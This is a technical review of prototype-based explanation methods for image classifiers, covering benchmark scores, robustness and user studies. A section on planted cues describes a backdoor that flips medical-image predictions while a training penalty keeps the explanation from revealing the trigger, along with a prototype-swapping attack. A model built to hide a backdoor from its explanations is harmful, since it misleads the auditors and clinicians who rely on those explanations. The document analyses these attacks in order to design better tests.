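Both scores depend only on where a factor peaks. Multiplying a factor by ten would multiply its contribution by ten but leave its scores unchanged, so the scores cannot show whether an explanation attributes too much to the head.

They also don't identify the feature that matters within a part. In a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, the box covers about a tenth of the image, enough for most of a small bird's head. A factor for a blue crown, a factor for a dark eye stripe and a factor that responds to any head could all score perfectly.

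A factor can also score as stable by always peaking on the background, because its box then contains no body parts before or after the noise is added. Such a factor would fail on consistency, which is a reason to report the two scores together.

The scores use photographs of a prototype's own class, but EPIC's channels belong to no class, so applying the scores to EPIC would require choosing which photographs to use. One option is to test each channel on the classes it supports most. However, a channel that responds to red could then highlight different parts in different species and fail despite having a clear meaning.

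### Birds with removable parts

Real photographs rarely come in pairs that differ only in whether the bird has a beak. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) solves this problem with computer-generated images. Its dataset has 50 artificial species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail, and software can render any bird again without one of these parts. Parts may also be removed at random from half of the training images, so that the network is trained on birds with missing parts.

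The benchmark converts every explanation into an importance value for each part. For a heatmap, this is the sum of the values within the part. Hesse and colleagues then calculate three scores, each from 0 to 1.

Completeness measures whether the explanation marks the parts that the network needs. The prediction should stay the same when only the marked parts remain and change when they are removed. The marked parts should also include enough parts to identify the species. An explanation could pass all these checks by marking the whole bird, so half of the completeness score depends on leaving out parts that barely affect the logit.

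Correctness compares the explanation's ranking of the parts with the drop in the logit when each one is removed. The score is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the rank correlation, so a score of 0.5 means no correlation. Suppose removing the beak lowers the logit by 5, the wings by 3, the tail by 2, the eyes by 1 and the feet by 0. An explanation that swaps the wings and the tail but ranks everything else correctly has a ρ of 0.9 and scores 0.95.

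The contrastivity test uses birds that share two parts with a second species and two different parts with a third. If a bird has the beak and tail of species A and the wings and feet of species B, an explanation of the logit for A should emphasise the beak and tail, and one for B the wings and feet. Guessing would score about 0.5.

| Method | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
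| Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| B-cos network | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| BagNet | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

Integrated Gradients is a post-hoc method that adds up each pixel's effect as a blank image changes into the real one. B-cos networks and BagNet have more interpretable designs. BagNet classifies small patches separately, then combines the results.

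ProtoPNet's correctness of 0.24 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.5, so it tended to rank the parts in the wrong order, partly because its boxes were poor. Of 1,000 patches that ProtoPNet matched with a prototype, only 510 touched a part that also appeared in the prototype, and 263 touched no part. Every method was weak on correctness, which may mean that a list giving each part a separate importance is too simple for these networks.

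The correctness score assumes that each part has its own effect. If a network can recognise a species from either its beak or its tail, removing only one may hardly change the logit, so both will look unimportant. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge this simplification and also acknowledge that artificial birds do not reproduce every difficulty of real photographs.

### EPIC and InfoDisent on FunnyBirds

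Borycki and colleagues report that EPIC ties for the best result on a ResNet-50 in a comparison that includes Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, B-cos and InfoDisent. If the comparison kept the original scores for the older methods, EPIC's mean is at least about 0.81. Struski and colleagues report that InfoDisent clearly improves on other explanations of a ResNet-50 and ranks among the top methods for a transformer. But InfoDisent's new head changes the predictions, so its score applies to the new classifier.

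EPIC's encouraging result may not depend much on the factors. Adding EPIC's signed contributions over all channels at each position cancels U, so the importance of each bird part would be the same for every invertible matrix. Setting negative totals to zero would then give the Grad-CAM map, up to scale, and Grad-CAM has a mean score of 0.69. A higher score must therefore come from a step that breaks this equality, such as showing only a few channels, removing negative values earlier or drawing boxes.

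A random rotation passed through the same steps would be the right control. If it scored as well as EPIC's trained matrix, the result would be evidence for how EPIC selects and displays channels, not for purity. Differences of a point or two should not settle the question, because the mean for Integrated Gradients on a ResNet-50 changed by 0.008 when Hesse and colleagues retrained the network.

FunnyBirds could test the factors more directly. A researcher could render a bird without its beak and measure whether the value of the channel whose pictures show beaks falls while the others stay the same. The benchmark's standard scores don't show this, because they combine the channels into an importance score for each whole part.

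### Whether the displayed factors settle the prediction

Removing parts tests the image regions that an explanation marks, but a user may also want to know whether the displayed prototypes are enough to produce the prediction. *Tell me why* (2025) adapts consistency and stability to FunnyBirds and adds a score for the fraction of a prediction that the displayed prototypes explain.

With EPIC, the top channels' share of a logit could exceed 100%, because other channels' contributions can be negative. If three channels contribute 6, 5 and −3 to a logit of 8, the top two contribute 11, or about 138% of the logit.

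*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2026) points out that images with the same prototype explanation can get different predictions. It sets a stricter standard by searching for conditions on the network's internal representation that guarantee the prediction.

With a linear head, it is easy to check whether the displayed channels guarantee the label once the range of each channel is known. Suppose the displayed channels put "blue jay" 6 points ahead of every other class. If the remaining channels can reduce that lead by at most 4 points, the label is guaranteed. If they can reduce it by 9, another image with the same displayed values could receive a different label. This test checks whether an explanation is sufficient, but not whether the pictures describe the channels correctly.

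### Noise that moves the credit

A network can also respond differently to two images that look the same to people. In *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021), Hoffmann and colleagues showed that noise or image compression could alter ProtoPNet's similarity scores. This weakness comes largely from the backbone, so it also matters for post-hoc methods. EPIC's channels are weighted sums of the backbone's channels, so a pixel change that alters the location vectors will usually alter EPIC's channels too.

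EPIC cannot change how robust the predictions are, because it leaves the network's logits unchanged, even on noisy images. But noise can change how the credit is divided while barely changing the logit, and the choice of U affects how much the division changes. In the two-channel example, suppose noise changes a location vector from (3, 4) to (3.5, 3.5), a shift of 14% of its length. The vector's score for the class rises only from 10 to 10.5.

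| Channels | Credit before the noise | Credit after the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 + 4 | 7 + 3.5 |
| Rotated | 10 + 0 | 9.8 + 0.7 |
| Invertible | 10 + 0 | 5 + 5.5 |

Under the invertible matrix, the first channel loses half its credit and the second becomes more important. This matrix can separate two similar vectors because it magnifies the difference between them, but it also magnifies noise in that direction. Comparing EPIC's orthogonal and invertible versions on noisy images would therefore be useful. A location score might not detect the problem, since a channel can lose half its value and still peak in the same place.

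*Beyond Patches* (Alehdaghi, Bhattacharya et al., 2026) reports that a newer network with built-in prototypes is more stable and more robust when parts of the image are hidden. Those results do not carry over to a post-hoc method, because it has to explain the features the original backbone provides.

### Birds explained by cars

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) attacked the prototypes instead of the photographs. They used ProtoViT, a descendant of ProtoPNet with a vision transformer backbone. They replaced each stored bird prototype with the vector of the most similar patch from a set of car photographs, then fine-tuned the network.

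Accuracy on birds fell only from 87.2% to 85.7% with the best of three backbones. It fell from 86.1% to 83.6% with the second and from 84.5% to 77.8% with the smallest. In one explanation, the eye of a least auklet, a small seabird, now matched a headlight with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4.

Baniecki and Biecek conclude that the model's measure of similarity differs from people's, and that plausible pictures of birds hide this. The experiment best supports a narrower conclusion, that the backbone encodes some pieces of birds and cars alike and that good accuracy does not show the prototypes are specific to birds. The attack used car patches selected because their vectors were already close to the bird prototypes, and fine-tuning could adjust for the remaining differences. In several examples, the matching patches did share a visible feature, such as an orange or black surface.

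The attack works on networks that store image patches as prototypes. Baniecki and Biecek note that PIP-Net doesn't store patches and is safe from this version of the attack. EPIC doesn't store them either, but its galleries offer less protection because they play no part in the calculation. Someone could replace every bird picture with a car picture without changing any logit. An auditor with the training photographs could detect the swap by retrieving the top images again.

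The same idea could be used to test EPIC's labels. If a channel's gallery shows blue heads, a search through car photographs would show whether a blue bonnet activates the channel just as strongly. If so, "blue" would be a better label than "blue head".

### Why deleting a channel repeats the algebra

*DGPExplainer* (2026), which presents a method for networks that process changing graphs, warns that prototypes extracted after training may be artefacts of the extraction method. In the last linear layer, deleting a factor always changes the logit by the contribution that the explanation gave, so comparing the two there can't show whether a prototype is an artefact.

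After EPIC's change of basis, each channel still adds its own term to the logit. Setting one channel's average to zero removes that term without changing the others, so the logit changes by exactly the contribution listed in the explanation.

In the two-channel example, deleting the first channel lowers the logit by 7, 9.8 or 5, depending on the basis. Each of the three explanations predicts its own drop exactly, although they assign different importance to their first channel. The same holds for the factors of Tan and colleagues, including the one they removed to correct the oboe's label.

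Deleting a factor can provide evidence when the rest of the calculation is not linear. The effect of deleting a factor at an earlier layer passes through ReLU and further layers, so it may not match any contribution calculated in advance. This is why the deletions in recurrent networks and GPT-2 were informative.

Even in the last layer, deleting a channel on many photographs shows which classes depend on it. If a channel represents crests, deleting it should mainly hurt recognition of crested birds. The algebra does not guarantee this pattern, because the pattern depends on which photographs activate the channel. However, a channel for a correlated feature, such as bark, could produce the same pattern.

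The drop in a single logit can also exaggerate a channel's importance. If a channel adds 4 points to both the "blue jay" logit and the runner-up's, deleting it lowers both equally and doesn't change the choice between them. A channel that adds about 4 points to "blue jay" on every photograph also does little to distinguish one photograph from another. Replacing its value with its average over the dataset, instead of zero, would show this, because the logit would barely change.

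### Editing the part in the picture

Editing the photograph tests the label because the edited image passes through the whole backbone, so the algebra of the last layer does not determine the result. Suppose a photograph of a bird has a logit of 12, of which a channel labelled "crest" contributes 4. If the label is right and nothing else responds to the crest, erasing the crest should remove about 4 points from that channel and leave the other 8 unchanged. The table shows this result and three others.

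| Logit after the edit | From the "crest" channel | From all other channels | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 8 | The label fits |
| 11.5 | 3.5 | 8 | The channel responds mainly to something else |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | The label fits, but other channels also use the crest |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | The crest matters, but not through this channel |

Comparing logits is not enough, because in the last row the total falls by the predicted 4 points even though the channel that was supposed to cause the drop does not change.

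Changing the crest's hue can narrow the label further. Replacing the tree trunk while leaving the bird unchanged can also help, because it would show whether the channel responds to bark.

Edits can also mislead, because a blurred patch or a visible seam may change the features for reasons unrelated to the missing crest. Hesse and colleagues avoided this by training on birds with missing parts, but a post-hoc method has to explain a network that may never have seen such images. A similar edit elsewhere in the photograph, where it should not matter, would help to measure the disturbance. Replacing the crest with a plausible crown from another bird, instead of a grey patch, would also help.

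Tredowicz and colleagues pasted other pixels over the parts that supported a class, but compared only the network's decisions. Their test therefore did not measure whether each part's score changed as expected from its label.

### Planted cues

Researchers can also plant a cue so that they know in advance what an explanation should show. In their second experiment, Baniecki and Biecek trained PIP-Net to change its answer whenever a small trigger patch appeared in a corner of a medical image. A simple version of this attack was easy to discover because one prototype marked the trigger. They then added a training penalty that kept the explanation similar with and without the trigger.

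On skin lesion images, with a ConvNeXt backbone, the trigger changed 91.0% of the predictions. Accuracy on images without the trigger fell from 87.6% to 87.5%. In one bone X-ray, the trigger changed the prediction from "abnormal" to "normal", but the box in the explanation marked another part of the image. The attack sometimes failed, and the explanation could then still reveal the trigger.

This is a worst case, since the network was trained to hide the cue. Ordinary training does not push a network to hide an accidental cue, such as a watermark. But even without the added penalty, the galleries could not have revealed the trigger, because none of the photographs used to make them contained it. EPIC's galleries also cannot reveal a cue that is absent from the photographs used to make them.

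EPIC has one protection against this kind of attack. Its signed contributions sum to the logit, so a trigger that changes the label must also change the complete list of contributions. However, the displayed part of the list might not change noticeably. Adding 0.005 to the contribution of each of 2,000 channels would raise a logit by 10 without making any single channel stand out.

For a fair test of EPIC, researchers could use a cue that nobody tries to hide, such as a small yellow square added to most training photographs of one species. They would train a ResNet-50 in the usual way and run EPIC. If the network had learned to rely on the square, the square should appear in the gallery of at least one important channel, and erasing it from a new photograph should reduce that channel's contribution. Repeating the test with several random starting values for U would show how reliably EPIC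 finds the cue, and using a random rotation would show how often the cue appears without training for purity.

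## What people learn from the explanations

Even a well-tested factor is of little use if people draw the wrong conclusions from its pictures. The papers on EPIC, InfoDisent, ProDG and PiPS all include user studies. In some of these, participants try to catch a network's mistakes or guess its output, while in others they judge how good the pictures look.

### The HIVE tasks

*HIVE*, short for Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations, is a set of experiments that mainly measure what people can do with an explanation. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) recruited nearly 1,000 people online, 50 for each study. In the agreement task, participants see a photograph and the explanation of a network's prediction, then judge whether the prediction is correct, with a 50% chance of being right by guessing.

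In the distinction task, participants see explanations for four classes and pick the correct class, so guessing is right 25% of the time. Later work on prototypical parts uses a simpler version, in which participants see only the two highest-scoring classes and pick the one the network chose. EPIC and InfoDisent use this version, where guessing is again right 50% of the time.

Kim and colleagues hid the class names so that participants could not answer just by recognising a bird such as a blue jay. Participants believed most predictions, whether right or wrong, which the researchers call confirmation bias. With ProtoPNet's explanations of bird photographs, they accepted 73.2% of correct predictions and 53.6% of wrong ones.

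*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes HIVE for having participants give fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, on which people differ widely. It adds that participants cannot follow the network's actual calculation because HIVE hides the activation values and sorts the prototypes by class. Kim and colleagues simplified the display because the full explanations overwhelmed people in their pilot studies. Their results therefore apply to simplified explanations, which are probably also what most users would see.

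### Accepting right and wrong predictions

Borycki and colleagues ran both tasks for EPIC, with 60 participants per dataset and 20 questions each. In the agreement task, participants judged whether a prediction was correct or incorrect and said whether they were fairly or somewhat confident. They accepted 63.7% of correct predictions on ImageNet and 61.1% on CUB-200-2011, but recognised only 44.7% and 29.4% of the incorrect ones.

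The scores on correct predictions mean little by themselves, since someone who accepted every prediction would score 100%. It is more useful to compare how often people accept correct and wrong predictions.

| Dataset | Explanation | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | EPIC | 63.7% | 55.3% | 8.4 |
| ImageNet | InfoDisent | 60.2% | 44.7% | 15.5 |
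| ImageNet | Grad-CAM | 70.8% | 55.2% | 15.6 |
| CUB-200-2011 | EPIC | 61.1% | 70.6% | −9.5 |
| CUB-200-2011 | InfoDisent | 80.7% | 57.3% | 23.4 |
| CUB-200-2011 | ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| CUB-200-2011 | Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |

In the EPIC study, participants accepted wrong predictions about birds more often than correct ones. If half the predictions had been wrong, participants would have judged about 45% of all predictions correctly, which is worse than guessing. Borycki and colleagues acknowledge that people struggled to identify wrong predictions and note that other explanation methods have the same problem. They do not test whether the bird result could be due to chance.

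The way EPIC chooses its pictures may contribute. It displays the channels that add most to the predicted class, so everything a user sees supports the label. A bird classifier also tends to confuse species that look alike. If it mistakes a crow for a raven, the gallery may show black feathers and a heavy beak, which the photograph also shows.

Such an explanation could be completely faithful, because the network may have relied on the feathers and beak while the user may not know that crows have them too. The agreement task measures whether an explanation helps people catch mistakes. A poor result points to a practical risk, that clear, coherent pictures can make a wrong prediction more persuasive, but it does not show that the factors are wrong.

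### Numbers copied between studies

The table gives only a rough comparison, because its rows come from different experiments. Borycki and colleagues copied the ProtoPNet and Grad-CAM figures from HIVE, which recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They copied the InfoDisent figures from Struski and colleagues. The EPIC and InfoDisent studies both used the Clickworker platform, with the same number of participants and questions. But participants in the InfoDisent study judged the predictions of InfoDisent's new head, so the two studies concern different classifiers.

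The published tables also give a spread after each average, and the spreads are not comparable. For ProtoPNet's 73.2%, the spread of 24.9 points describes how much participants differed from one another. EPIC's spread of 48.0 points matches the formula for single answers, each scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong:

√(0.637 × (1 − 0.637)) ≈ 0.481

EPIC's spread follows almost automatically from its average of 63.7% and does not measure differences between people. InfoDisent's much smaller spread of 9.0 points does appear to measure differences between participants. The two figures therefore do not show that EPIC's participants disagreed far more than InfoDisent's.

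### Guessing which class the network chose

In the two-class task, EPIC's participants chose correctly 56.8% of the time on ImageNet and 55% on CUB-200-2011. InfoDisent's participants scored 59.3% and 64.7%, respectively. For CUB-200-2011, the figures that both papers took from earlier studies range from 51.5% for ProtoPNet to 67.9% for LucidPPN, with PIP-Net at 60.0%.

EPIC's results are only slightly better than chance. If people either knew the answer or guessed, 56.8% accuracy would mean they knew about 14% of the answers and guessed the rest. The reported p-value for ImageNet, 0.0008, is about what 600 independent answers would give. But each person gave several answers, and one person's answers tend to resemble each other, so the result is less certain than the p-value implies.

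InfoDisent may do better because its head concentrates the evidence in fewer channels, so a short display contains more of what determined the prediction. EPIC explains a logit that may depend on hundreds of small contributions.

People could also beat chance without understanding the factors, by choosing whichever gallery looks more like the photograph. The channels that support a class often activate on images of that class, so this strategy should work fairly well even with badly mixed channels. Two control groups would help separate these possibilities. One could see galleries from a random rotation of the same network, and the other could see five ordinary training photographs of each class. If these groups also scored about 57%, the study would provide no evidence that EPIC's trained channels help.

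### ProDG's higher score

For ProDG, Borycki and colleagues report that participants scored 73% on ImageNet, and they list this beside 57% for EPIC and 59% for InfoDisent. These figures can't be ranked, because ProDG's task was easier. The EPIC and InfoDisent studies compared the class the network chose with its second choice. ProDG's participants saw two sets of generated pictures, one made from the names of strongly activated classes and the other from the names of random classes, and picked the set that better matched the photograph.

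For a photograph of a tortoise, the runner-up might be a terrapin, while a random ImageNet class might be a picket fence. Most people could reject the fence without knowing anything about the network, so it is a little surprising that more than a quarter of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was lower on CUB-200-2011, where even a random class is another bird.

The study was probably small. Each person answered this question for three ImageNet photographs, and the reported p-value of 0.00003 corresponds to roughly 60 to 80 answers. That would mean 20 to 27 participants and a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

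Participants also compared pictures from ProDG, InfoDisent and EPIC, and chose the set that best explained the photograph. On a scale where a lower rank is better and 2 would mean no preference, ProDG averaged 1.85, InfoDisent 1.95 and EPIC 2.20. According to the paper's text, ProDG differs significantly from InfoDisent but not from EPIC. This cannot be right, because the gap of 0.10 between ProDG and InfoDisent is smaller than the gap of 0.35 between ProDG and EPIC, and the test applies the same threshold to both. For three methods and N sets of rankings, the threshold is

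2.24 × √(2/N)

A gap of 0.10 would be significant only with about 1,000 sets of rankings, and a gap of 0.35 would then be significant too.

The text is probably a misreading of the paper's diagram, in which a line connects methods that do *not* differ significantly. If so, people preferred ProDG to EPIC, and InfoDisent was not clearly different from either. Even that preference would not show which method describes the network best, because participants couldn't see what the network had computed.

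### Liking a picture and predicting a network

In a user study of PiPS, Adamczyk and colleagues asked 26 people to rate its explanations from 1 to 5. Similarity between the prototype and the photograph averaged 3.15, where 3 meant "partially similar". Coherence among the pictures in a row averaged 3.56. Ratings of whether the prototype's feature was present in the photograph averaged 3.60, between "hard to tell" and "rather visible".

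Adamczyk and colleagues report that all three averages are significantly above 3, but the similarity result is borderline (p = 0.043). The test statistics are far larger than 26 independent observations could produce, so the test must have treated each person's ratings as independent of one another. The similarity score might not be significantly above 3 in a test that accounted for repeated ratings by the same person.

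Comparing ratings with the midpoint of a scale is also a weak test. Ratings of the network's raw channels, or of a random rotation of them, would show whether training the matrix had improved the pictures. Another question asked people to compare the segmentations of PiPS with those of ScaleProtoSeg. PiPS doesn't change its base network's output, so this question compared the networks and could not measure the quality of the explanations.

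None of these questions required people to predict what the network would do or to spot its errors. Someone can find a row of wheels coherent and see a wheel in the photograph without knowing whether the network would still label the object a bus if the wheels were hidden.

HIVE's results suggest that people are not very good at judging their own understanding. Participants rated their understanding 3.8 out of 5 after the task, but 3.5 once they saw their scores. They still valued explanations enough that, on average, they would choose a network without them only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses, or 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses.

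People's sense of similarity can also differ from a network's. For ProtoTree, participants' ratings of how well patches matched had a correlation of only 0.06 with the network's similarity scores. A post-hoc gallery may have the same problem, because people will look for similarities among its patches that matter to them.

People may also overlook a fault that an explanation shows. In *When more precision is worse* (2026), participants did not seem to care whether a concept-based explanation indicated that the AI had used a scene's background. A gallery that includes tree bark or a watermark can expose a shortcut only if viewers recognise that the network should not use such features.

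### Prototypes in the clinic

In medicine, a convincing mistake can harm a patient. But Le and colleagues found that most medical-imaging papers with explicit prototype explanations evaluated them by showing only a handful of selected pictures, comparing heatmaps with lesions marked by experts, or scoring the prototypes. They recommend checking first that an explanation is faithful, then that it is clinically meaningful, and finally that it is useful to clinicians.

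In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and a junior obstetrician to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images of its head. The model was an adapted ProtoPNet, so its prototypes were part of the model rather than added after training. Each clinician made estimates for 65 images, first without help, then with the model's prediction, and finally with the prototypes as well.

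| | Without help | With prediction | With prediction and prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Average confidence (out of 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The predictions clearly helped. The further improvement with prototypes was not statistically significant, but confidence rose significantly. With only ten participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The increase in confidence may also have come from practice, since everyone completed the stages in the same order.

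Individual results varied widely around the averages. When prototypes were added, one clinician's average error fell by 7.1 days and another's rose by 4.6. Four of the ten did worse. Those who later called the explanations helpful tended to have improved, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand predicted who would benefit. One participant found that the heatmaps and boxes "often bore no relationship to the test image".

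Nicolson and colleagues define over-reliance as moving towards the model's estimate when it is less accurate than the person's first estimate, and under-reliance as failing to move towards it when it is more accurate. Neither definition depends on how accurate the person's final estimate is. Suppose the true age is 200 days, a clinician first estimates 190, and the model estimates 220. If the clinician then changes the estimate to 200, this counts as over-reliance even though the new estimate is exactly right, because the model's estimate was further from the true age than the clinician's first one.

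By this measure, the prototypes had no significant effect on how appropriately the clinicians relied on the model. In the last stage, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance. The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so most clinicians would have done better by following it more closely. Prototypes do not always make people trust a model too much, and may make them trust it too little if the prototypes seem irrelevant.

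Other studies do link reassuring explanations to over-reliance. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, found over-reliance especially where explanations seemed highly reassuring or clinicians were short of time. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations made participants more confident but not more accurate. They were right 49.8% of the time when they saw only the AI's answer and 48.8% when they also saw an explanation. *GRAPE* (2026), which presents a prototype method for medical images, warns that plausible prototypes may not be faithful and could anchor a clinician's judgement, though it does not test this on clinicians.

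### Designs that may reduce over-reliance

One way to try to reduce over-reliance on a model is to present reasons why its prediction might be wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which these counter-explanations reduced over-reliance compared with explanations that only supported the AI's answer. It proposes showing them when a user's trust is high. Nicolson and colleagues point to cognitive forcing, which means designing a system so that people must think about the evidence before they accept an answer. For example, a clinician might have to record an estimate before seeing the model's.

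Letting users correct an explanation may make them less likely to reject correct predictions. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) studied networks that first detect named concepts, such as a bird's wing colour, and then predict the class from them. When the network detected concepts wrongly, people tended to reject correct predictions. This tendency appeared weaker when they could correct the concepts, but the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042).

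EPIC could similarly let users switch off a channel they doubt, although the effect on the label would depend on the chosen basis.

Showing several classes side by side makes people compare the evidence, but they still struggle to identify the correct class when the network is wrong. In HIVE's four-class task, Grad-CAM users picked the correct class 71.2% of the time when the network was right but only 26.4% when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected by chance.

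A better display might focus on what separates the top two classes. Suppose a network gives "blue jay" a logit of 12 and "Steller's jay" a logit of 11.5. Three channels add 4, 3 and 2 to "blue jay", so EPIC would probably display them as the main reasons for the prediction. But if they add 4, 3 and 1.8 to "Steller's jay", they account for only 0.2 of the 0.5-point lead. Ranking channels by the difference between their contributions to the two classes would put those that added most to the lead first, and displaying the lead would show users that the choice was close. EPIC could do this without retraining the network, since it already has the numbers. The new display would still need a user study, because participants in EPIC's study did only slightly better than chance even when they saw explanations for both classes.
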